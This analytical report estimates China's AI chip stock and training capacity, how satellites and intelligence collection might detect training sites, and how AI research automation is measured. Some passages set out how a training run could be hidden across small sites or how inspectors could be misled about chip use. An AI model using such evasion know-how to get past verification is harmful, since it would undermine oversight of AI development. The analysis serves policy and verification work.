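The other method starts with sellers in China, where selling these chips is legal and sellers advertise. In 2024, *Wall Street Journal* reporters found more than 70 distributors, and *New York Times* reporters found nearly 100 shops claiming to have the chips. Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each might sell in a year (204 to 12,000), then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. Before that allowance, multiplying the two low figures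 gives fewer than 8,000 chips, and multiplying the two high figures gives 1.8 million.

| Route | Median, H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Chips leaving legal supply chains | 530,000 | 180,000–1.6 million |
| Chips on sale in China | 700,000 | 230,000–2.3 million |
| Combined | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |

The combined range is narrower than either of the other two because Epoch AI averaged random draws from them. Averaging is reasonable if the two methods go wrong for different reasons. But some of the same chips and news reports probably appear in both, so the combined range may be too narrow.

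Agreement with other estimates is also weaker support than it looks, because the estimates are not fully independent. CNAS put the 2024 total at about 140,000 chips, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000, and a ChinaTalk analyst put the total through 2025 at 452,000 H100-equivalents. But the ChinaTalk analyst started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI took part of its market model from CNAS. An intelligence analyst should give the three estimates roughly the weight of one and a half independent ones.

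Trade records offer a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling could explain the gap, because smugglers have to hide a shipment from the exporting country but have much less reason to hide it from Chinese customs. At the price per unit of computing power in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. That is an upper limit for this one route, since some of the servers may not be AI servers, and trade statistics can disagree for reasons other than smuggling, such as goods passing through a third port.

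### Chips rented abroad

A Chinese company can also use chips outside China by renting them from a cloud provider in a country such as Malaysia. US rules have generally permitted this, subject to sanctions checks and limits on use. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report that cites the *South China Morning Post*, puts China's remote access at the equivalent of one million H100s in 2026, rising to 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

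The usual way to test such a number is to compare it with the total number of chips available to rent. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* starts with about 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025. Removing sales to China and to companies that do not offer cloud services leaves 16 million, and removing what US frontier developers have reserved leaves about 9 million. One million would be about a ninth of what remains. That makes the number plausible but does not confirm it. Cloud providers know who pays them, though a customer may be a shell company. ChinaTalk wants the US government to require providers to verify their customers' identities, as banks must.

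Rented chips should be counted separately because a government can cut off access to them. A new rule may end a lease in Malaysia, but chips already inside China will keep running whatever the US government decides. In November 2026 the US government acted against both smuggling and overseas rental, according to the commentator Parekh (2026) in *AI*. The forecast of 2.8 million dates from October, before those actions, so it is probably too high now.

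### Adding up the terms

Chips that have failed or gone out of use must also be subtracted from the total. Companies announce new clusters but seldom report shutting down old ones, so we assume that 5% of the stock, or about 90,000 H100-equivalents, had been lost this way by the end of 2025. The error can't be very large, because most of the computing power comes from recent chips and older ones are too slow to add much.

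| Term | H100-equivalents | Date | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports and chips made in China | about 1.2 million | end of 2025 | Company sales, factory output, memory supply |
| Smuggled chips | 660,000 (290,000–1.6 million) | end of 2025 | Prosecutions, press investigations |
| Retired chips | −90,000 | end of 2025 | Assumption |
| **In China** | **about 1.8 million** | end of 2025 | |
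| Rented abroad | about 1 million | 2026 | Press report |

Uncertainty about smuggling alone would put the total number of chips in China anywhere from about 1.4 million to 2.7 million. The central estimate of that total is about 9% of the 20 million chips sold worldwide.

An analyst can also estimate the number of chips from demand. A separate ChinaTalk analysis starts with demand for AI in China and divides by the share of chips in use at any moment. Its central value for that share is 20%, within a range of 10–30%, and changing it by one percentage point changes the total by about 186,000 H100-equivalents. If the calculation is a plain division, that sensitivity implies a total of about 3.7 million, and the full range of shares gives totals from about 2.5 million to 7.4 million. Chips rented abroad or bought since 2025 may explain some of the difference from the supply count of 1.8 million.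 But nobody outside the companies knows what share of the chips is in use, so this method is too imprecise to overturn the supply count.

### How many chips one model needs

A developer's chips set a limit on how large a training run it can complete:

> operations = chips × operations per second × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful work. It falls well below 100% because chips wait for data from memory and from one another, and because some of them fail. Take 100,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, which is about an H100's speed in the more precise 16-bit arithmetic, and run them at 35% utilisation for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds:

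> 100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 × 7,776,000 ≈ 2.7 × 10²⁶

The formula also gives the number of chips needed for a run of a given size. For 10²⁶ operations, a developer would need 100,000 ÷ 2.7, or about 37,000 chips. Changing a single assumption changes the estimate substantially.

| Assumption changed | Chips needed for 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|
| None | 37,000 |
| Utilisation of 20% | 64,000 |
| 180 days instead of 90 | 18,000 |
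| 8-bit arithmetic at twice the speed | 18,000 |
| H20s instead of H100s | 245,000 |

The last row is relevant to the Pentagon's statement that DeepSeek and its parent had stockpiled about 50,000 Hopper-series chips. The Hopper series includes the H100 and the H20. With 50,000 H100s, DeepSeek could complete such a run in 66 days, but with 50,000 H20s it would need more than a year. A report that counts chips without naming the model can therefore be too imprecise to estimate how long a run would take.

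### How well compute predicts capability

Until recently, many analysts would have said that training a frontier model took at least 10²⁶ operations. California's and New York's AI laws use that figure as a threshold for defining frontier models. On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 were trained with fewer operations than that, including some that set new performance records, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports. His colleague Sam McCandlish added that people generally overestimate how much computing power Anthropic's models take to train, and that many took far less than 10²⁶ operations, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

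Outsiders' estimates of a training run can be too high even when they know the model's price, speed and behaviour, which is a problem for anyone estimating Chinese training runs. In a LessWrong discussion started by *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the commentator Vladimir Nesov explained how his estimate for one family of Claude models had gone wrong. Partly from what Anthropic charges customers, he had inferred a training run equivalent to about 50,000 H100s. He now thinks about 25,000 is more likely.

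Nesov also pointed out that "most" allows for exceptions. Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more than 10²⁶ operations, and those are the models a president would ask about. He guesses that the first version of Fable 5 used 3 × 10²⁶, and thinks newer methods could now produce an equally good model with a third of that. If his guess is right, 10²⁶ operations would be enough for a model roughly at the frontier of mid-2026, but not of December.

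Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms. His figures show how far training technique can separate a model's ability from its raw size. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical pretraining losses, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first long stage of training, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of general capability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. These differences came from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success.

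Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* similarly explains that when European officials drafted the EU's AI Act, pretraining took 90–99% of the compute that went into a model, so a count of operations was a fair guide to ability. Developers now also rely on synthetic data, distillation and reinforcement learning, which official counts often miss. Epoch AI still regards pretraining compute as a primary driver of capability. More compute should still produce a better model when the developer and methods stay the same, but it is a much less reliable basis for comparing models from different developers or years.

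A Chinese company with 37,000 H100s could not necessarily build a model as good as Claude, because Anthropic used its own algorithms, data and training tasks, and keeps most of them secret. A developer whose methods were a third as efficient would need about 110,000 chips for the same result. Analysts therefore have to estimate the number of chips and the efficiency of the methods together, because a good released model is consistent with many combinations of the two.

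### Why the national total still matters

By the figures above, 37,000 H100-equivalents are about 2% of the chips in China. Every estimate in the range is therefore large enough for some Chinese developer to train one strong model, so the national total is almost useless for judging whether one could. The total does matter for everything else a developer does with chips.

Suppose two companies, one with 100,000 chips and one with a million, each use 37,000 to train the same model. During training, the smaller company has 63,000 chips left for other work and the larger has 963,000, about 15 times as many. The two models would score the same on tests, but the larger company could serve far more customers, run far more copies of the model as programmers or hackers, and try many more ideas for the next one. 凤凰网 reports that Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI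 research, because developers need so much of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that researchers without compute cannot find out which of their ideas work, a limit that would apply to automated researchers too.

No single Chinese company has the whole 1.8 million, either. ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and others compete for chips, and most of them have large businesses to run. Epoch AI notes that all the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 had about as much computing power as one American developer, xAI, had at the time. The state could in principle pool chips for a single project, and the national total shows how much such a project could draw on. To estimate one developer's computing power, analysts need data on what that developer has bought and leased.

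### Would a training site stand out?

Analysts can also look for large clusters by their electricity use. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 81,000 H100-equivalents, with 170 megawatts of power for its servers, excluding some cooling. At that rate of 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, 37,000 would draw about 78 megawatts. Newer Nvidia chips need much less power for the same work. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that 15 million H100-equivalents worldwide need a little over 10 gigawatts, and at that rate 37,000 would draw about 25 megawatts. A site full of smuggled Nvidia chips could therefore draw a third as much power as a site with the same computing power that used Huawei's chips.

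A site that draws 25 to 80 megawatts needs a substation and rows of cooling equipment, both of which a satellite can photograph. But it would not stand out. *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) reports that China had 633 large and very large data centres in 2023, and an aluminium smelter can draw several hundred megawatts. Analysts would need some other reason to pick out the site.

A developer could also hide a training run by splitting it across sites. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that distributed training could let groups of perhaps 5,000 chips act together as one large cluster. Eight such groups would be enough for the run in the example, and each would draw 3 to 11 megawatts, like an ordinary data centre. Splitting a run makes it somewhat less efficient, so a company with nothing to hide has little reason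 to do it. Scher and Thiergart expect developers to keep using a few large sites unless an agreement bans large runs. They would rather track chips from the factory onwards, because the supply chain is narrow and a hidden data centre may be hard to find. Tracking works best for chips not yet sold. The several hundred thousand chips that smugglers have already moved may be traceable only as far as a warehouse in Malaysia.

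### What images of Horinger show

Horinger shows what analysts can learn from imagery when they know where to look. Epoch AI used satellite images to follow the site from October 2023, when the land was being cleared. It judged that the first building was working by June 2025, because the structure was complete and some of the cooling tower fans appeared as coloured streaks. Moving blades leave these streaks because a satellite records different colours at slightly different moments. In March 2026, water vapour hung over some of that building's towers, while a crane still stood over a second building. By May the crane was gone, fans were turning at the second building too, and cars were parked outside. A third building was running in August. Infrared sensors could provide further evidence by detecting waste heat.

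Pictures like these show a building's location, size and pace of construction, and roughly when it began operating. Its cooling equipment gives an upper limit on its power use, since nearly all the electricity that servers use ends up as heat. Its power lines and transformers give a second upper limit.

Satellite images don't show the chips inside the buildings, so Epoch AI inferred their number from company disclosures, the chips Huawei had available, their efficiency, and a report that about 76% of the racks in the surrounding district were in use. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) put the campus's capacity at up to 286 megawatts, and 76% of that is close to the 216 megawatts that Epoch AI projects for the end of December. If all the racks were in use, the site would have about a third more chips but look the same in satellite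 images.

Cottier and Bye estimate that Horinger, one of China's largest AI data centres, has about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, a SpaceX site in Tennessee. Their result is still precise enough to be useful, because no plausible error about racks would close that gap. By the training formula, the whole campus could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about six weeks, assuming that Huawei's chips run at half speed in 16-bit arithmetic and reach 35% utilisation.

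Imagery cannot show whether it has ever done so. Huawei owns the chips, but Cottier and Bye think that the campus serves many different users. Its servers suit both training and inference, which means answering users' requests. Power use might offer a hint, since customer demand tends to rise and fall over the day while a training run continues through the night. But a steady load could equally come from thousands of small experiments, or from office work that customers have queued for the night. Scher and Thiergart think it would be difficult to tell what work a chip is doing from its power consumption if a government were trying to mislead inspectors, even with inspectors on the site. A company could move 20,000 chips from answering customers to testing its researchers' ideas without any change visible in satellite images.

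## Open sources and secret collection

A company's employees know how it uses its chips, something satellites cannot show. Some of what they know becomes public when they publish papers, change jobs or recruit colleagues. To learn the rest, an intelligence agency needs a source inside the company or access to its communications.

### What open sources yield

| Open source | What it can show | Why it can mislead |
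|---|---|---|
| Research papers | Who works on what, and with whom | Companies hold back their best methods |
| Technical reports on new models | Design, training methods, sometimes chips and cost | The developer chooses what to include |
| Job advertisements | Which skills a laboratory wants, and where it is growing | An advertised post may stay empty |
| Procurement notices | What public bodies buy, and from whom | Private companies rarely publish them |
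| Company filings | Owners, investors, research spending | They appear late, and shell companies hide owners |
| Researchers' careers | Where expertise is gathering | A move may have personal reasons |

Most of these sources reveal intentions better than abilities. *China's Advanced AI Research* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2018 article in which Chinese military academics called for more research on using artificial general intelligence (AGI) in weapons. AGI usually means AI that matches people at most mental tasks. The article shows that some people in the military wanted such research, but not that anyone paid for it or that it worked.

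### The CSET watchboard

Hannas and colleagues at CSET, the Georgetown research centre, wanted to know who in China was taking which steps towards general AI, by which they meant software that can work by itself in unfamiliar situations. They built a prototype "watchboard" that alerts analysts to signs of progress.

They started with a list of about 30 organisations in three fields: mainstream machine learning, AI modelled on the brain, and devices that connect brains to computers. They then added Chinese presenters at AGI conferences since 2009, scientists at institutes for brain-inspired AI, and authors from a limited search of Chinese journals. They used email addresses to confirm where the institute scientists worked, and put all of this into a database that links people to organisations, so an analyst can see who writes papers with whom. Much of the work was cleaning the data, because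 the same person or institute often appears under several names.

The software then periodically searches the database, a large collection of scholarly papers, and news and other web pages for a list of keywords. Analysts read the matches and decide what matters.

To choose the keywords, the team first listed possible indicators. Some applied to any secret or fast-growing technology, such as bigger budgets, new buildings, unusual purchases, concentrations of computing power, recruitment of foreign specialists, and the "disappearance" of important researchers or lines of research. Others were specific to AI, such as work on continual learning or the theft of another developer's AGI plans. The keywords were in English and Chinese and included "recursive self-improvement" and "seed AI", both terms for AI that improves itself. The team expected to use 100 to 200 terms at a time, including the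 names of selected scientists.

The published list, which the team called a first attempt, has mistakes. The list's Chinese term for "architecture search", a way of designing neural networks automatically, uses the word for the architecture of buildings. Its term for "intelligence explosion" means "knowledge explosion". It also includes "relative strength index", a stock-market measure that shares the abbreviation RSI with recursive self-improvement. A search for the wrong phrase returns irrelevant pages and misses relevant ones, and an analyst who doesn't read Chinese would not notice.

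A larger problem is that a watchboard detects only what its designers thought to look for. The 2022 keywords do not include "language model", though every leading Chinese model of 2026 is based on that technology. Asking experts might not have helped, since 74% of the Chinese AI researchers in the team's 2020 survey said brain-inspired AI would lead to AGI.

### An early find and a miss

The watchboard had an early success at Xiamen University in south-east China. A 2017 survey of AGI projects worldwide had dropped the university from its inventory. In 2021 Hannas and colleagues searched again and found a new AI institute there with an unusually large number of tenured or tenure-track posts. One professor had said the key to AGI was the problem of "catastrophic forgetting", in which a model loses old skills as it learns new ones. The university's researchers had written 93 papers with colleagues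 at the technology company Tencent and 46 with colleagues at Huawei.

The team concluded that Xiamen was returning to AGI research, if it had ever stopped, but acknowledged finding no "hot" programme. Joint papers show that people work together but don't show how good their systems are.

They missed Wuhan, an inland city with several large universities, even though nobody there was hiding anything. Wuhan University's School of Information Management published 1,249 AI papers in Chinese journals in 2020, which ranked it second in China, and it had ranked first in 2015. The school is best known for library and information science, so many of those papers may have had little to do with building more capable AI.

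The funding was a better clue. China's national science foundation gave a Wuhan professor $10.2 million for a brain-mapping system, more than the combined value of the 69 AI-brain grants the team had counted for 2018. The team left the grant out of its totals as an outlier because it was so large, but an analyst looking for surprises should check outliers first. The team also overlooked the opening of a big AI computing centre in Wuhan in May 2021.

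### What the Wuhan study adds

*Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou 2025), a longer study by three of the same researchers, describes two state-funded groups in the same development zone in the city. One, led by the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation and working with Huawei, builds a large model called Zidong Taichu. The other, led by Peking University, is building a "social simulator", a virtual society of millions of people. Officials would use it to manage the city, and its designers expect AI to become more general by learning from what happens in it.

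The study shows how much a reader of Chinese can piece together from public material. The simulator group's two leaders had spent years at American universities, where US defence agencies funded some of their research. Job advertisements show that the Beijing institute behind the simulator idea was still recruiting in early 2021, so the researchers infer that the first Wuhan plan, which appeared that May, probably began without it. A funding guide from China's national science foundation confirmed that the state backed this kind of simulation.

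But most of the evidence comes from the people promoting the project. One of its leaders said in June 2024 that the "basic platform" was complete, and version 1.0 followed in October. The study's sections on the simulator report no independent test of what it can do.

The published computing figures are also a reason for some caution. The study reports that Wuhan expected to have 30 exaflops (30 × 10¹⁸ operations per second) of computing power in 2025, the highest concentration of any Chinese city. If the figure refers to 16-bit arithmetic, that is about 30,000 H100s, and a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take the whole city about 110 days. The AI computing centre alone had 0.4 exaflops, or about 400 H100s, and would need more than 22 years for the same run.

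This doesn't settle the matter, because the simulator's designers want AI that learns from less data, and their approach might need less computing power. Hannas and colleagues think Wuhan could matter far more than DeepSeek's early work did. So far, DeepSeek has published models that outsiders can test, while the simulator has produced mainly announcements.

The researchers also take the DeepSeek surprise as evidence that the United States and its allies lack a reliable system for tracking Chinese AI. Officials' reactions in January 2025 support this view, although outsiders cannot know what the agencies' classified reports contained. The researchers had an interest in this conclusion, since they had proposed such a system.

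### What human and signals intelligence could add

Secret sources could help most with four things that Chinese developers rarely publish.

**Unreleased results.** A dated internal test report would show how good a model was before its release and how long the developer had held it back.

A company's internal plans could show what it intends to train next, which approaches it has abandoned, and how much of its research it hopes to automate with AI.

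Chinese officials may have told a company to withhold a model, share it with the military or concentrate on industrial uses. A record of such orders would help analysts explain why Chinese developers trail.

**Allocation of compute.** An internal record could show how many chips serve customers and how many run experiments.

An intercepted document records what people wrote at the time, but often without the context needed to interpret it. A human source can explain why a company made a decision, but may exaggerate, misremember or know only one team's work. Both can also pass on false information accurately. A research manager who wants more chips has reason to exaggerate results to the company's directors, and a spy who copies the manager's report copies the exaggeration. A stolen test score has the same weaknesses as a published one, such as contamination, and the analyst can't rerun the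 test without the model.

Chinese security services could also plant false reports. IFP recommends that US agencies and AI companies use counterintelligence operations to "track and mislead" industrial spies, and China can do the same to American spies. Analysts should therefore trust a secret report more when independent evidence supports it, such as a released model or a visible building.

Scher and Thiergart suggest using human sources more openly, to check compliance with an international agreement. They expect whistleblower programmes and staff interviews to work well, because these have strong precedents and can verify many kinds of claim. China would have to protect employees who talked to foreign inspectors. Without an agreement, Chinese law could treat such conversations as espionage.

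### Could a large secret project stay hidden?

Nobody has published evidence that China has a large secret project to build advanced AI, so the rest of this discussion is speculation about how such a project might be found.

The chance of detecting a secret project would depend mostly on its size. A single large training run would need only about 37,000 H100-equivalents and might not stand out. A project meant to overtake the leading US developers would need far more for experiments. If it had 500,000, it would be using over a quarter of China's stock, and Chinese companies already short of chips would notice the loss. It would also draw between about 340 and 1,050 megawatts, depending on whether it used Huawei's or newer Nvidia chips. The state could spread the chips over dozens of sites, but more builders, suppliers and local officials would know something about the project with each additional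 site.

The project might also be discovered because its researchers stopped publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and correctly concluded that the work had become secret. Many AI researchers publish frequently and have colleagues abroad, so people would notice if a hundred well-known ones suddenly went silent.

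But silence is weaker evidence in AI than it was in physics, because companies also stop publishing to protect their products. IFP notes that OpenAI described GPT-3's design and training data in detail in 2020 and that Google published detailed scaling results in 2022, but that US companies now disclose very little. That change was not a sign of a secret government project.

The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people and stayed hidden from most Americans, but Soviet spies infiltrated it. A determined intelligence service might similarly discover a Chinese AI project on that scale, even if the project stayed out of the newspapers.

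Wuhan is a reason for doubt, because if specialists could overlook an AI complex that its backers advertised, they could also overlook one that its backers wanted to hide. Hannas and colleagues noted in 2022 that China has moved sensitive research away from the coast since the 1950s. An intelligence agency has more people and better sources than a university research centre, but it also has many more subjects to watch.

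A secret project inside an ordinary AI company would be harder to detect. The chips would already be there, the researchers would keep their jobs, and electricity use might not change. The company could continue releasing good models while keeping a better one for itself or the state. None of the visible signs would help, so US intelligence would depend almost entirely on human sources and intercepts to find the project.

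CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) finds that AGI is the guiding aim in Silicon Valley but not in China's AI community, though it is becoming a higher priority for Beijing. This is one reason to think a crash programme less likely. The report also warns that AGI's arrival may be neither a single event nor observable, in which case even a well-placed source might not recognise it.

If China ran a separate state project with several hundred thousand chips, US intelligence would probably notice it within a year or two. A much better model inside an existing company could plausibly stay hidden for months. Confidence in both judgements is low because historians can study only the secret projects that somebody eventually discovered.

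### The Institute for Progress's proposals

The most detailed public plan for improving collection on Chinese AI is in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, August 2026). It proposes changes to how the agencies organise their work, who sees the results and what they watch for.

The first is a joint organisation for Chinese technology targets, set up by a classified White House memorandum. Staff from the CIA, the NSA and the FBI would work in one place with common leadership and computer systems, so that someone running human sources could sit beside someone reading intercepts. This would address a weakness, since no agency publicly has the lead on Chinese AI. But Hannas and colleagues wrote in 2022 that joint task forces last only months and that no existing intelligence agency is suited to run a technology watchboard. Setting up the organisation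 by presidential memorandum might help it last longer, but the next president could cancel the memorandum.

Second, analysts of Chinese technology across the agencies would get access to all the raw human and signals intelligence on these targets. At present, an analyst may see only a finished report, after someone without technical training has cut the important details. A China specialist might overlook a passing remark about failed training runs that an AI engineer would find very informative.

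Wider access also makes a traitor more dangerous. Between 2010 and 2012, Chinese authorities dismantled much of the CIA's network in China and killed or imprisoned many of its informants. The agencies could reduce the risk by removing names and other details that identify a source, but those details often help analysts judge whether the source is reliable.

IFP also wants the agencies to hire AI specialists from private companies under contract. The government probably needs their expertise. When Hannas and colleagues briefed a US government working group on AI, the group first asked how they defined AI. But people who understand frontier training are scarce, companies pay them very well, and few of them also read Chinese and hold a security clearance. Many of the best qualified work for developers that compete with the Chinese companies under study, and those developers benefit if Washington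 thinks China is close behind. The agencies would need both money to hire specialists and rules on conflicts of interest.

The organisation's analysts would also warn senior officials when Chinese AI posed an imminent risk, when somebody was evading chip controls, or when a developer was breaking a safety commitment. Evasion of chip controls is the easiest to define because it leaves evidence such as shipments and payments. "Imminent risk" is much harder, since analysts would have to agree in advance on which signs justified a warning. Officials would learn to ignore the alerts if the threshold were too low, but a high threshold might mean the warning came too late.

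Crisis exercises can make intelligence on China's AI look easier to get than it is. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes six runs of an exercise in which participants advising a president start with reports from US intelligence agencies. A real adviser might never receive such a report.

Finally, IFP wants the agencies to find out where foreign competitors have large amounts of compute and how they use it. It compares this with tracking nuclear material that could be used in a bomb, which US agencies do to support international inspectors. It proposes combining human sources, intercepts, satellite and infrared images, and records of the chip trade. If the United States and China agreed to limit automated AI research, each would want to know that the other had no undeclared data centres. The agencies might have to check for them before better verification technology was ready.

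The nuclear comparison is useful, but it makes AI look easier to monitor than it is. Nuclear material is radioactive and few facilities can make it, whereas AI chips give off only heat and hundreds of thousands of them sit in ordinary data centres.

IFP does not estimate the cost of the new organisation or the monitoring, but it asks for 184 staff and at least $84 million a year for CAISI, more than eight times its recent budget. Secret collection against well-defended companies would probably cost far more. By comparison, Hannas and colleagues thought about eleven people, six of them linguists, could maintain their watchboard. A team of that size would be worth funding even if it only helped intelligence agencies decide where to direct secret collection.

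### Stokes on espionage and escalation

Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official who wrote CNAS's report, doubts that the agencies are organised the right way for this work. He notes that for decades the US government has not set up its intelligence services to gather technological secrets through espionage. Hannas and colleagues attribute this in part to Washington's long refusal to pass foreign intelligence to private companies. Washington refused partly because it had no fair way to divide the benefit among them, and partly because American companies were far enough ahead in technology to manage without it. China has run a technology-monitoring network since 1958, and Hannas and colleagues estimate that it employs about 100,000 people.

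IFP's proposals imply much the same criticism, since the government would not need to create an integrated organisation for Chinese technology if it already had one. But neither Stokes nor IFP can show from public documents how the agencies work today, and the agencies may have reorganised without announcing it.

CNAS recommends a technically sophisticated way to track the inputs to AGI and important performance thresholds, and preparations to reverse-engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first. In early September, Stokes said that the Pentagon, the NSA and other agencies should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures, including strikes on Chinese data centres. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* that Stokes thinks cyberattacks to sabotage AGI "might not provoke large-scale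 retaliation".

An intruder who can read a laboratory's files can often damage them too, so a Chinese official who discovers American access cannot easily tell whether it is for spying or sabotage. If Washington openly discusses strikes, even ordinary collection may look like preparation for an attack. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, called it the "height of recklessness" to bomb data centres because of how someone might use them in future. The evidence is also far too weak to justify a strike. Analysts can mistake a data centre's purpose, and a wrong guess could start a war between nuclear powers.

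Open-source work carries less risk, but it can provoke a reaction too. Hannas and colleagues acknowledge that a foreign government may regard a watchboard as an unfriendly act. They reply, fairly, that China monitors American technology on a much larger scale, but Beijing can still close its sources. In April 2023, CNKI, the Chinese journal database that supplied much of the watchboard's material, cut off foreign users from some of its collections.

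Chinese developers may also choose to publish less, especially if they catch up and have more to protect. US agencies should therefore keep copies of public papers, job advertisements and model weights while they are available. An archive would show which researchers and subjects had later disappeared from public sources, though it would not reveal new work.

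## What it takes to automate AI research, and how it is measured

Even an agency with a source inside a Chinese laboratory would need to know what to ask. There is no simple answer to how much of the laboratory's research AI does, because research consists of several jobs, and current models are excellent at some and poor at others. Nearly all the public evidence about this concerns US models. The most detailed comes from Anthropic, which in 2026 let outsiders examine some of its internal records.

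### The steps of a research project

Suppose a team wonders whether a model could learn from its own failed answers. The project would have six steps.

| Step | In this project | Main skill |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a question | Is learning from failed answers worth three weeks of work? | Research taste |
| Design an experiment | Pick a model, some tasks and an existing method to beat | Research taste |
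| Write the code | Change the training program | Engineering |
| Run it | Start the job on a cluster and restart it when it crashes | Engineering |
| Read the result | Is a gain of two points real or luck? | Research taste |
| Decide what comes next | Drop the idea, fix it or try it on a larger model | Research taste |

Real projects repeat this loop many times, and the labels are rough, since designing a good experiment also takes engineering knowledge. Epoch AI divides the work into six categories and over sixty tasks, and rates each task from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. The AI researchers interviewed in *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) expected engineering to be easier to automate than coming up with ideas, and so far they have been right.

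Automation also comes in degrees. Companies draw the lines in different places, but four stages are enough for most purposes.

| Stage | What AI does | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Assistance | Answers questions and writes pieces of code | Everything else |
| Delegation | Carries out experiments that people have specified | Choose questions, design experiments, judge results |
| Supervised research | Takes a question and returns a finished study | Choose questions and judge the study |
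| Full automation | Runs the whole loop, including the choice of questions | Little or nothing |

At the end of November 2026, the AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* described AI agents that write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments. In some projects they also propose and test ideas, but people still set priorities and decide which results to pursue. This puts them at the delegation stage, with some supervised research. Teams within one company can be at different stages, so a single label for the whole developer would hide those differences.

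### Time horizons

The best-known measure of the engineering side is METR's time horizon, which is how long humans take to do the tasks that a model completes 50% of the time. Most of the tasks involve software. *Automating AI Research* (2026), an Import AI newsletter article by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, gives a time horizon for each year up to May 2026.

| Year | Model | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
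| 2022 | GPT-3.5 | about 30 seconds |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | 4 minutes |
| 2024 | o1 | 40 minutes |
| 2025 | GPT-5.2 | about 6 hours |
| 2026 | Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours |

From GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, the time horizon grew 180-fold in just under three years, doubling every four to five months. METR originally estimated a doubling every seven months, or growth of 3.3 times a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about METR's later revision of its tasks, put recent growth at ten times a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. The post also predicted a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of developers' compute.

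Newer models are probably well beyond 12 hours. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* indirectly estimates 87 hours for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, by converting the model's score on an index of general capability into 2.86 doublings of Opus 4.6's 12 hours. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview completed two of three AI research tasks that would take a person more than 40 hours, so an estimate of that size isn't absurd.

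A model with a 12-hour horizon cannot necessarily replace a researcher for 12 hours, because it fails half its attempts at tasks of that length. In February, METR estimated that Opus 4.6's horizon at 80% reliability was only about an hour. The tasks also have a clear goal and a way to check success, whereas in research somebody has to choose the goal.

### Anthropic's measurements

IFP summarises several Anthropic results that go further. On a task that involves speeding up model training, Anthropic's models now do much better than people with the same time limit. Over eight months, they also improved rapidly at the company's technical staff's "open-ended" tasks, which have no clear specification and several possible approaches. In a separate project on an open problem in AI safety, models improved performance by 97% and two human researchers improved it by 23%, each with five to seven days.

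The safety project seems to show research taste, since the models had to propose hypotheses as well as test them. But Kirgis and colleagues, a Princeton-led group discussed below, list what appears to be the same experiment among tests that a computer can score. An agent with an automatic score can try many variations and keep whatever raises the score, which requires less judgement than deciding what is worth measuring. The comparison group was also very small, with only two researchers.

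Anthropic has also surveyed its staff about how much AI helps them, but this is its weakest evidence. One survey suggested that Mythos had made employees four times as productive. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research doubts this figure and asks exactly what employees were asked and how long they spent answering. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the staff survey in it was too small, too coarse and too poorly framed to show much about risk. People are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up. In a METR experiment with early-2025 tools, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they used AI but thought it had made them faster.

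### Two tests that agents failed

Epoch AI tested whether a model could make a discovery by itself (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Epoch chose SDPO, a training technique recently invented by humans in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. It then asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, neither of which had seen the SDPO paper, to invent a technique that would beat a strong existing method. Each model had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access, and had to do everything from finding ideas to analysing results.

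On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But it also made training much slower, and adjusting for time lowered the figure to 15%. Even that small gain seems to have come from methods Sol had already learned. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

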